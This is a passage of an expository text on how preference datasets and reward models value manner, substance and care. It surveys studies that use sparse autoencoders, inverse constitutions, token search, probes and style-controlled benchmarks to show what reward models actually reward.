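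The result is a list of 1,536 numbers that no person could interpret. Movva and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each difference from a short list of features, using only a few at a time. They allow 32 features per dataset, with about four active for any one pair. A feature's value is positive if reply A shows more of it, negative if reply B does, and zero if the replies don't differ in that respect.

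GPT-5 then reads five pairs with high values for a feature and describes how the replies in each pair differ, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs and marks which reply in each pair the description fits better. The team drops the feature if these marks don't correlate significantly with the feature's values. In an average dataset, about 20 of the 32 features pass this test. The mean correlation is 0.33, so a short description captures only part of what the feature responds to. The researchers advise reading the underlying pairs before drawing conclusions.

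The prompt for GPT-5 requires concrete attributes and gives "is helpful" as an example of a description that isn't concrete enough. This requirement makes the descriptions easier to check, but it also puts the method in the position of Theo, the outsider who tries to predict the insiders' verdicts from neutral descriptions. If annotators reward kindness, it will appear in the results as something else, such as an informal tone or an offer of emotional support.

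The labels come in only at the last step, a regression that estimates how much each feature matters:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The feature's value is z, and ℓ is the difference in word count. Attentive replies are often longer, so without ℓ in the formula, β would also reflect any preference for length. The formula doesn't adjust for anything else that tends to accompany the feature, such as accuracy.

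Movva and colleagues report each result as a change in win rate, which is how much more often reply A wins when it shows the feature than when reply B shows it, with length held constant. Because they shuffle which reply is A, a change of +10 points means that a reply with the feature beats one without it about 55% of the time.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. A dataset can measure a preference if the replies in a pair differ in the relevant respect, and annotators express that preference if the difference predicts which reply they choose. The first two steps of the method find measurable preferences without using labels, so a developer can run these steps before paying annotators.

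If the two replies to every prompt were equally attentive, annotators' choices couldn't show that they cared about attentiveness, even if they cared a great deal. A reward model trained on those choices wouldn't learn it either, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two replies' scores, and anything the model added for attentiveness would cancel out. The developer would need pairs of replies that differ in attentiveness, because more annotators or better instructions wouldn't help.

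The way developers generate replies heavily affects what a dataset can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations with an assistant about values. PRISM sampled replies from 21 language models, and these replies differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. For Community Alignment, the developers had one model write four replies that reflected diverse values. Those replies are fairly uniform in style but differ in content, for instance in whether they recommend luxury or budget options. PRISM would therefore be more useful for learning about tact, and Community Alignment for learning which advice people value.

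The prompts also matter, because a factual question, such as one about the boiling point of ethanol, leaves little room for a reply to show care. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the prompts in several public preference datasets by type of task. Requests for information made up 51% of HelpSteer2 and 49% of UltraFeedback. More conversational tasks, such as planning, brainstorming and role play, accounted for only 2–6% each.

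### How much of the choice the features explain

To check that the features capture something real, Movva and colleagues used them to predict the annotators' choices and compared the results with those of an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Their measure was AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random pair that response A won above a random pair that response B won. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, where guessing gives 0.5. Averaged across datasets, a handful of describable features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

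The average hides large differences between datasets. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two chatbots' replies, the features recovered 93% of the advantage. On HH-RLHF, the comparisons that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, they recovered only 30%, with an AUC of 0.587 against 0.789. The method therefore explains least about the dataset most directly meant to capture helpfulness. This could be a sign that helpfulness is hard to describe in neutral terms, as McDowell would expect. It could also have more ordinary explanations, such as that the features describe only the replies, while the reward model also processes the prompt.

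Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they preferred a reply, and the method never had access to these explanations. Movva and colleagues had a language model check 5,000 of them against the four features most active for the pair of replies. The explanation mentioned at least one of the four in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. This is decent evidence that the features correspond to things annotators notice. It is weaker evidence about what they liked, because the checking model counted any mention of a feature as a match, whether the annotator described it as a merit or a fault.

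Three machine-learning researchers from outside the team also rated 47 features that predicted choices. By majority, they found all 47 understandable and 41 useful for learning what people prefer.

### Features that bear on help and care

The team removed most prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because correctness could dominate people's choices on those prompts and embeddings are unlikely to represent it. The results therefore describe how people choose between replies to open-ended requests, and probably miss many factual errors. If two cover-letter replies were equally confident but only one accounted for the missing certificate, the method might barely detect the difference.

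These are some of the features closest to help and care. Share of pairs is how often the two replies differ in that respect.

| Dataset | What the reply does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out social and systemic critique | +12 | 10% |
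| Community Alignment | Focuses on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | −5 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Is impersonal and analytical | −9 | 11% |
| PRISM | Offers generic emotional support instead of practical advice | +7 | 11% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance | +10 | 18% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |

The preference for direct advice in HH-RLHF is understandable, since someone who asks how to word a letter doesn't want to be asked what kind of letter. But Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these labels may learn to avoid uncertainty altogether, even where it is warranted. The grieving man who asks whether he could have prevented his wife's death might be best served by a question about what he wants to know, which is the kind of reply these labels penalise. The annotators don't seem to have disliked every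 question, however. Another feature, which combines targeted clarifying questions with concrete suggestions and resources, raised the win rate by 6 points. A reward model would need to learn to distinguish questions that help the user from those that only delay an answer.

Annotators in Community Alignment preferred optimistic replies, which could look like a wish to be told that all is well. The feature's full description makes this less likely, because the optimistic replies leave out criticism of society and its systems, which most users hadn't requested. Replies that emphasised environmental sustainability did far worse, at −34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. In one pair, a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected reply began by urging the user to put sustainability first. Movva and colleagues conclude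 that annotators were rejecting irrelevance, which may also explain why they rejected much of the social criticism. A reward model could still learn that optimism scores well, and then score the reply that encourages the woman to send her faulty letter higher.

In the other two Community Alignment rows, annotators disliked both impersonal replies and replies about feelings. These results are compatible if people want a reply written for them that doesn't dwell on emotions they never mentioned. Many of the prompts concern topics such as trips and websites, where talk of empathy would be out of place. The PRISM figure is in the opposite direction, but only 13 of PRISM's 23 features were statistically significant, so its smaller effects should be treated with some caution.

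On Reddit, the preferences come from readers who upvote comments, most of whom are not involved in the problem being discussed. They may reward a story because it is moving or funny. But an anecdote from someone who went through a similar divorce can help, perhaps more than a list of steps. An assistant has no such experience, so a model that learned to imitate these anecdotes would have to invent them. Reddit readers also reward practical help, since concise, direct advice raised a comment's win rate by 31 points.

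The strongest effect in the LMArena dataset is the dislike of refusals. When the team read the pairs where the feature was most active, they found mostly appropriate refusals of toxic requests, each paired with a reply that complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the reply that complied. They may well have found it more helpful, in the narrow sense that it gave them what they asked for.

Annotators in different datasets also disagree about the same feature. Movva and colleagues had a language model look for a common set of features in 10,000 pairs of responses from each dataset. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. A critical stance that stresses harms and bad consequences made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit but less likely in Community Alignment. Developers often mix several datasets for training, which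 can give a reward model contradictory evidence about whether bad news is welcome.

### Why adding the prompt made little difference

When Movva and colleagues included the prompt in the text they embedded, their predictions did not consistently improve. This seems at odds with the idea that helpfulness depends on the person's situation, but they suggest that a reply often reveals what the user asked for. For example, a reply that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" contains both the destination and the budget.

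The explanation is plausible for trips to Rome. It works less well for care, because a reply reveals the user's situation only if it addresses that situation. The reply "You left out the certificate. Put it in the first paragraph" doesn't show that the user was rejected three times in a month. A sentence of sympathy has the same embedding whether the user was distressed or had only asked about fonts.

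The mathematics of the method also limits what we can conclude from the result. Both replies answer the same prompt, so subtracting their embeddings removes much of what the prompt contributed. The regression then gives each remaining feature the same weight in every situation. If a curt reply is unkind in most conversations but kind when the user has ten minutes left to submit an application, a single weight can only average the two effects. The formula needs interaction terms, which multiply features of the prompt by features of the reply, to let the weight on curtness change with the deadline.

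The team did try interaction terms. Averaged across datasets, AUC rose only slightly, from 0.717 with replies alone to 0.726. On HH-RLHF it rose from 0.647 to 0.674, closing about a fifth of the gap to the reward model. This gain was modest, but it occurred in a dataset about helpfulness, where one would most expect the situation to matter. General tastes in tone and format probably explain many choices whatever the prompt, and the experiment was probably poorly suited to finding what explains the rest.

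The method is better at detecting differences between annotators. Most people in Community Alignment preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A focus on emotions and empathy was among the five features on which annotators varied least, and its average effect in that analysis was close to zero. Annotators seem to have agreed in giving it little weight, at least for the requests in that dataset. These labels don't show whether the same people would want empathy after a bereavement.

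### Changing the labels

Once a developer knows which pairs carry an unwanted preference, she can edit their labels. Movva and colleagues took the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the labels, so that the refusal became the preferred reply. They trained reward models on the original and the edited data and tested them on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark described earlier. On its safety questions, where guessing would score 25%, the model trained on the original labels scored 8.9%, and the model trained with 1,000 labels swapped scored 46.2%. Scores on the other parts of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction following, did not change significantly.

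The first model's score of 8.9% is far worse than guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe replies quite reliably. It is impressive that 1,000 edits could undo this, but a model that fails more than half of the safety questions should not be relied on. The team also ranked 30 chatbots by LMArena's scoring method, once with the original labels and once with the swapped ones. Sixteen moved by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

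The voters wanted the toxic story, so swapping the labels overruled them rather than recovering what they meant. This is defensible for toxic requests, where nearly all the pairs with high values had the same fault. Care would be harder to repair this way. A developer who swapped the labels wherever encouragement had beaten guidance would correct the pair in which a warm reply misses the certificate, but spoil the pair in which someone needed encouragement rather than a checklist.

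### Compressing labels into principles

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) approach the same problem by starting from the judgements and looking for a short list of written principles that would reproduce them. Developers normally write the principles first and have a model judge by them.

A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to the data, and the method ranks the principles by how many more labels they get right than wrong. The top few, often five, become the constitution. A language model then judges pairs using only this constitution, and the researchers count how often it agrees with the original annotators.

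On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human comparisons, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators about equally often with and without a constitution. It had already learned similar preferences in training, so the test couldn't show whether the principles explained anything. The researchers then reversed every label. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time without a constitution and 66% of the time with one. The method can evidently pick up preferences that differ from the judge's, but the test is least informative about ordinary data, which is the main kind a developer would want to use it on.

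Findeis and colleagues derived constitutions from 100 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. The principles often concerned a helpful tone and engagement with the user, which are closer to manner than to substance. Across three other datasets, a principle favouring the more casual and friendly reply matched the annotators' choice only 41–44% of the time, so annotators more often chose the less friendly reply. Unlike Movva and colleagues, Findeis and colleagues did not hold length constant, and the friendly replies may have lost because they were shorter. Length probably doesn't fully explain the preference in PRISM, however, where a neutral, formal tone raised the win rate by 9 points even with length held constant.

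Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking ten features or principles from each. With length held constant, 43 of their 50 features predicted choices significantly, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. None of the principles captured the dislike of refusals on LMArena. However, counting significant predictors favours a method that produces many narrow features, and the researchers acknowledge that the two methods can complement each other.

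The methods also differ in the kind of language they use. A principle can include an evaluative word such as "polite" or "helpful" and leave the judge to work out what it requires in each case. This makes principles better suited to thick concepts but less revealing, because a developer learns very little from finding that annotators preferred the more helpful reply. By default the method also discards any principle that applies to fewer than one pair in ten, so if only one user in twenty is in distress, a principle about how to treat them would not reach the constitution.

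### Labels at odds with a reward model

Both methods try to explain the labels, whereas Djuhera and colleagues ask whether the labels are right. They scored the replies in five public datasets with a separate reward model and checked whether the preferred reply got the higher score. In four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, it did in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, which consists of code with planted bugs.

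Some of the disagreement comes from how people assembled the pairs. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each reply separately, and Djuhera and colleagues turned the mean ratings into preferences. Many of those pairs contain replies of nearly equal quality, so the preferred reply may have scored only slightly higher. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 sometimes gave both replies the same score, so the choice between them was arbitrary.

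The researchers describe the remaining conflicts as misaligned preferences, but the reward model may be the one at fault. Developers train it on preference data too, so it can share the faults of that data or add its own. Some disagreement is also normal. When Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Community Alignment's own labels, it predicted only 68.6% of the choices it hadn't seen. A 20–30% rate of disagreement therefore doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, but developers can use the disagreements to pick which pairs to reread.

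Djuhera and colleagues instead used the scores to filter the pairs. They kept those where the reward model agreed with the label, mostly with prompts that a language model had rated good or excellent, and combined them into a new dataset. It was 30% smaller than the best of the originals, and a Llama model trained on it averaged 56.0% across 14 benchmarks, up from 54.0%. The benchmarks cover areas such as knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, but none tests whether a reply suits the person who asked.

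The filter might do harm when it comes to care. An annotator who preferred the curt reply because of the deadline would often disagree with a reward model that favours warmth, and the filter would delete her judgement as noise. Low-rated prompts tend to lack context or leave the user's intention unclear. People in difficulty often write like that, and a clarifying question is most useful for such requests.

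### Predictors and reasons

A feature can predict a choice without being the reason for it. Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure that their features cause people to prefer a reply. Findeis and colleagues make the same point about principles. Very different sets of principles, or constitutions, can fit the same labels equally well, and their software displays a warning about this whenever it generates a constitution. The absence of a harmful principle also doesn't show that a dataset is free of the corresponding bias.

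Annotators' explanations show what a feature that predicts their choices can leave out. One annotator, who had asked about a coastal bike tour, chose a reply because its list format helped her understand the planned route. Movva and colleagues correctly count this as a match with the feature for itemised lists, but that feature doesn't include how the list helped her. Another annotator chose the most structured of several plot outlines, but the most active feature for that pair concerned time management, presumably because the outline gave each scene a length in minutes.

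A reward model that has learned from such choices to favour lists may give a higher score to a bulleted reply to the woman with the cover letter, even though she has no route to follow and needs one missing line.

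## Inspecting what a trained reward model values

Preference labels usually fit several rules, so a developer can't be sure from the labels alone which rule her reward model learned. To find out, she has to examine the trained model. Researchers have done this by scoring every possible one-word answer to a question, by splitting the score into features with readable names, and by training small classifiers to detect what information the model holds about a reply.

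### Scoring every one-word answer

Language models build text from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and other short strings. Nobody could score every possible reply to the woman with the cover letter, but when a question calls for a single word, researchers can score every token in the vocabulary. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, a team at the University of Oxford did this with ten publicly available reward models. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", tried each token as the reply, and sorted the tokens by score. Reward models built on Llama, Meta's family of language models, have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma have about 256,000. With this exhaustive token search, nobody has to guess beforehand what the model might have learned.

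One small Gemma-based model gave some of its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity", "wonder" and "HOPE". Words such as "Hitler", "massacres" and "ransomware" scored near the bottom, but so did "blacks" and "pathologist", which tied at −9.25. The score for "pathologist" may be noise, but the score for "blacks" fits a pattern of low scores that the team found for references to several identity groups, including Jews, Black people and gay people. The team suspects that harmlessness training is responsible. If such words occur mostly in hateful replies that annotators rejected, a reward model can learn to treat the words themselves as a sign of hate. It could then give a reply a lower score for respectfully mentioning the user's identity.

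Some of the ranking has little to do with value. The reward models overrated common tokens. They also distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones when the team asked about the greatest thing, but did the opposite when the team asked about the worst.

### Values that come from the base model

The ten models also differed considerably from one another. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one starting from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Since the data was the same, the most likely cause of the difference was the base model, the language model that a developer starts from.

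Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), most of whom had worked on the earlier study, followed it up in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, to score words from lists that psychologists had compiled. One list covers agency, which concerns pursuing one's own goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which concerns relationships with others ("love", "friends"). The other covers five moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each prompt and model, the researchers found the median rank of the words in each category.

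The study used 54 rewordings of two questions, half asking about the best thing and half about the worst, such as "What is the best thing in the world? Please answer in one word only." The results therefore hold across phrasings but not across a range of topics. The table shows which group of reward models ranked each kind of word higher.

| Words about | As the best thing | As the worst thing |
|---|---|---|
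| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Fairness | Llama | No clear difference |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |

If the rankings reflect value, the group that ranks a kind of word higher as the best thing should rank it lower as the worst. This holds for words about agency, communion and care, but not for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity. One group may therefore give those last three kinds of words higher scores whatever the question.

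The groups differed on agency and communion by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a moderate difference that leaves a lot of overlap. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models lean towards agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones, since their top ten still averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

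Christian and colleagues then looked for the same difference in the base models. They compared how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to answer the prompts with each of 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. They found the same difference in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions, so it evidently existed before anyone trained a reward model.

They also turned the difference between two language models into a score. Direct preference optimisation uses the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities in place of a reward, and the same calculation works for any two language models. Junk tokens that neither model would ever write can have enormous ratios, so the researchers weight each one by the average of its two probabilities:

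score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. Suppose Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and Llama 20%. The score is 0.4 × log(0.2/0.6), or about −0.44. A token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a trillion has a far more extreme ratio, but its score is practically zero. In the real data, "Freedom" scored highest of the roughly 85,500 tokens the two models share, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

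### How much preference data it takes to narrow the gap

Christian and colleagues found that preference training only partly overwrote what the base models started with. They trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs from a dataset called Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stopped closing. As the models moved towards each other, the Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

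The researchers also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but the gap narrowed appreciably only with roughly 100,000 pairs, about ten times as many as HelpSteer2 has.

Even training on 100,000 pairs did not always close the gap between models. A reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, leaned towards communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the other two after that training. A striking gap also remained between Llama- and Gemma-based models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That comparison is harder to interpret, because the other team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text and may preserve its leanings as well.

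The leanings may persist because few preference pairs bear on them. A choice between two travel plans, for example, provides little evidence about love and freedom, so a reward model probably keeps much of the leanings it started with on such matters. Christian and colleagues conclude that developers who choose a base model are choosing values as well as performance.

### What a ranking of words leaves out

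A reward model that ranks "love" above "freedom" associates love with good answers to a very general question. That doesn't mean a developer who wants a caring assistant should start from Gemma. Caring for the woman with the cover letter largely means helping her get a job, and a good reply to her might well mention skills and success, which are agency words. The attentive reply that misses the certificate could easily contain more communion words than the curt reply that names it. Token search can't show which reply would score higher, because its prompts don't describe a person or a problem.

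Christian and colleagues acknowledge that short answers limit the questions they can study, and that comparisons between models with different vocabularies need caution. They also argue that the patterns are not limited to single words, citing the earlier study, which used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to search for high- and low-scoring answers of several tokens, including some of two and some of nine. This technique, which comes from research on attacking chatbots, repeatedly swaps tokens to push a score up or down. The longer answers showed the same qualitative patterns, which they describe as preliminary evidence that the findings generalise. It is weak evidence about ordinary replies, because this kind of search often produces strings that nobody would write. The researchers also didn't train an assistant against any of these reward models, so it is unclear how much the leanings would affect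 its advice.

### Features inside the reward model

Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to describe how replies in a dataset differ. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead builds one into the reward model, so every score is a sum of contributions from separate features.

They first train the autoencoder on the internal state of a Llama model, halfway through its layers, using 50 million passages of general text. For the smaller of their two base models, the autoencoder learns about 49,000 features, and at most 144 can be active at once. The team then discards the second half of the network and trains the rest on preference pairs in the usual way, with the reward defined as:

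reward = Σ(z × w)

Here z is how strongly a feature is active, and w is its learned weight. A developer can therefore see exactly how much each feature added to or subtracted from a score. The design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. The largest version, with about 4 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above several much larger models.

There are tens of thousands of features, too many to interpret by hand, so GPT-4o describes each one from examples of text that activate it. Feature 36785 is labeled "Guidance and support", which sounds like a component of care, and has a positive weight of 0.00036. The team gives three examples of text that activates it: a message that ends "Take care!", an offer to help with something else or just chat, and an explanation of how a well-crafted story makes a struggle against oppression feel rewarding. The first two would suit the end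 of almost any conversation, and the third doesn't offer anyone support.

Other labels are just as loose. The feature labelled "Ethical considerations" also responds to an invitation to ask more questions. The same sentence about reusable code is an example for both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice".

The positive weight shows that the score rises when feature 36785 is active, but not that the model rewards support. The feature might instead track friendly endings. Endings may also have an unusually direct influence on the score, because the reward model computes it from its internal state at the last token of the reply. Deciding between these explanations would require checking whether the feature is active for the reply that names the missing certificate and drafts the line, and whether adding "Take care!" to a useless reply also activates it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge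 that the autoencoder's training does not guarantee that its features will match human concepts.

To test whether changing a weight could change the model's behaviour, they multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe replies and rescored the RewardBench 2 data. Scores for the preferred replies to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores barely moved. However, the other scores combined unsafe replies with replies about mathematics and other subjects, so a rise among the unsafe replies alone could have been hard to see. A developer who instead increased the weight of "Guidance and support" might get an assistant that gives more support, or one that only ends its replies more warmly.

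### Probes for separate qualities

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal state to see what information that state contains. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to build MRMBench, a benchmark that tests reward models on harmlessness and the five HelpSteer attributes.

Just before a reward model outputs its score, it represents the prompt and reply as a long list of numbers. Huo and colleagues freeze the reward model and train a linear classifier to predict the reply's rating from that list. The easy version of each task has two labels, such as helpful and unhelpful, and the hard version has three. The accuracies below are percentages for GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, a strong reward model, and for a baseline built on the same Llama model.

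| Quality | Easy, GPM | Easy, baseline | Hard, GPM | Hard, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9 | 80.4 | 87.3 | 75.6 |
| Helpfulness | 71.1 | 66.3 | 71.8 | 64.1 |
| Correctness | 72.6 | 69.4 | 51.5 | 46.5 |
| Coherence | 69.9 | 67.0 | 68.6 | 67.6 |
| Complexity | 91.1 | 89.1 | 59.6 | 56.1 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 79.1 | 63.0 | 61.9 |
| **Average** | **79.6** | **75.2** | **67.0** | **62.0** |

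In the easy version, GPM leads the baseline by about ten points on harmlessness and by less than five on everything else. Huo and colleagues found that no reward model ranked high on all six qualities. They suggest that the training data may cover some qualities heavily and others too little, or that current training methods balance them poorly.

The absolute figures are harder to interpret, because a classifier can do well by always choosing the most common label. This seems to have happened in some of the results. Five reward models, built on Llama, Mistral and Gemma, all score exactly 90.9% for complexity in the easy version. A small Gemma-based model scores 71.7% for helpfulness with both two labels and three. If 71.7% is the share of helpful replies in the test set, then GPM's 71.1% is no better than guessing "helpful" every time. Huo and colleagues put the share at about 58% after merging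 the ratings. If that figure holds for the test set, the probe did detect some information about helpfulness.

Even a perfect probe would show only that the reward model has certain information, not that the score depends on it. The imaginary reward model that scores only warmth might still encode whether a reply names the certificate. A probe would detect this information even though it never affects the score.

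Huo and colleagues provide some evidence that probe accuracy matters. They trained ten reward models, using two Llama models and five amounts of data, then trained an assistant against each. For every quality, probe accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often people or an AI judge preferred the resulting assistant to the original. For overall quality the correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.34 for RewardBench accuracy. But the reward models differed mainly in how much data they were trained on, and more data could improve both probe accuracy and the assistant without any direct link between them.

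The researchers also used labelled examples to identify doubtful scores. While training an assistant, they ignored any reply whose internal representation was far from every group of labelled examples. This raised the assistant's win rate from 57.3% to 62.5%, whereas ignoring the same number of replies at random lowered it to 54.3%. The reward model's scores are apparently less reliable for replies unlike those that people have rated.

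None of the six qualities covers tone, tact or attention. Huo and colleagues explain how to add new ones, with fairness and ethics as trial cases, so someone could build a probe for care. That would require thousands of replies that people had labelled as caring or uncaring. If those people confused care with friendly phrasing, the probe's results would reflect that confusion.

### Benchmark rank and social bias

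Developers can also choose a reward model by its RewardBench score, which averages accuracy over ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) asked whether high-scoring models are also less socially biased. Social bias matters for care because relying on a stereotype about someone's group is a way of failing to attend to the person.

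They tested 27 reward models, 24 of which had published RewardBench scores, and analysed five strong ones in detail. Some of their tests have right answers, such as picking the safe reply to a dangerous request or the action that respects a moral norm. They used two other tests for bias. StereoSet offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of the same text, and WinoGender changes only the pronoun in a sentence about someone's occupation.

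RewardBench scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on the tests that have right answers. The correlation was 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes and 0.52 with avoiding religious ones. It was −0.37 for gender stereotypes, which was not statistically significant, and −0.09 for the size of gender bias on WinoGender. A high rank therefore gives some information about racial and religious stereotyping but very little about gender bias.

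A single bias score can hide differences between categories. Skywork's Llama-based reward model chose the stereotype in 51% of all StereoSet pairs, close to the neutral 50%, but in 64% of the pairs about gender, 58% of those about professions, 43% of those about race and 40% of those about religion. Different tests of the same bias can also give different results. ArmoRM showed almost no gender bias on WinoGender, yet it chose gender stereotypes on StereoSet more often than the other four models did.

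The correlations for race and religion seem to depend on the base model. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only with others from the same family, the correlations fell to −0.06 and −0.01. This fits the evidence that reward models keep some of the base model's values, although the families may also differ in their preference data and training methods.

InternLM2-7B avoided stereotypes more than the other four models, but partly by favouring irrelevant sentences. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also had the models choose between a stereotypical sentence that followed from the text and a sentence that had nothing to do with it. The other four chose the relevant sentence in 87–95% of pairs, while InternLM2-7B chose the irrelevant one in 56%. If a developer used it to select an assistant's replies, it might favour evasive answers to people who mention their race or religion, though the researchers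 did not test this.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected these results. When the researchers added an instruction to continue the text, InternLM2-7B chose the relevant sentence in about 87% of pairs and no longer avoided stereotypes overall. INF-ORM-70B had the highest RewardBench score of the five models. On a test of moral common sense, it picked the acceptable action in 39% of pairs when the researchers asked whether an action was acceptable, and in over 99% when they asked for a description of an acceptable action.

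## Testing whether the reward follows manner, substance or fit to the person

A developer can't learn which of a reward model's features move the score in an ordinary conversation just by inspecting them. To find out, she can change only one thing about a reply and compare the two scores. For example, she can score the same reply with and without a sentence of sympathy to see whether the sentence raises the score.

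It is hard to change one feature of a reply while keeping the rest fixed. Making a reply warmer usually makes it longer, and shortening it usually removes some content, so it can be hard to tell what such an experiment has measured.

### A two-by-two test

The four cover-letter replies form a small experiment because they combine two manners with two levels of substance. Suppose a reward model gives them these invented scores.

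| | Names the missing certificate | Misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Attentive** | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| **Curt** | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of manner. An attentive manner adds 1.2 points when the reply names the certificate and 1.4 when it doesn't, an average of 1.3. Comparing the columns shows the effect of substance. Naming the certificate adds 0.5 points to an attentive reply and 0.7 to a curt one, an average of 0.6. Both raise this reward model's score, but manner raises it about twice as much as substance does.

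The imbalance causes a mistake in only one comparison. The kind but useless reply scores 1.6 and the curt but useful one scores 0.9, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the useless reply a 0.67 probability of being preferred. The model correctly ranks the other three pairings of a reply that names the certificate with one that misses it. A developer who tested it only on replies with the same manner, or on pairs where the more useful reply was also kinder, would find nothing wrong.

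### Correctness against style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar design to 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, and GPT-4o wrote most responses of both kinds. Earlier benchmarks often took the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well just by recognising the strong model's style.

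Some of the errors are very small. In one example, the correct reply explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the incorrect reply differs only in saying "entanglement" instead of "superposition". One reward model gave the correct reply 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47. The incorrect reply's score rose to 4.66 when it included an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

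Liu and colleagues produced every response in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings, bold type and bulleted lists. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which they sorted into three groups.

| Correct response | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed with Markdown |
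|---|---|---|---|
| **Concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct response is the more elaborate one in an easy pair and the less elaborate one in a hard pair, as when the warm reply fails to mention the certificate and the curt one names it. A reward model that scored only elaborateness would get every easy pair right, every hard pair wrong and about half of the normal pairs right, while one that ignored style would do equally well on all three.

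In 2024 the best model overall, an early one from Skywork, correctly ranked 89.0% of easy pairs, 74.7% of normal pairs and 46.6% of hard pairs. Guessing would get 50%. On hard pairs about mathematics, the Skywork model's accuracy was only 28.4%. Thirteen of the twenty leading models did worse than guessing on the hard pairs.

The best scores have since risen a great deal. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports results for a newer series of models. At the sizes below, their easy scores are all between 90% and 93%, but their hard scores depend much more on size.

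| Model in the Skywork V2 series | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 |
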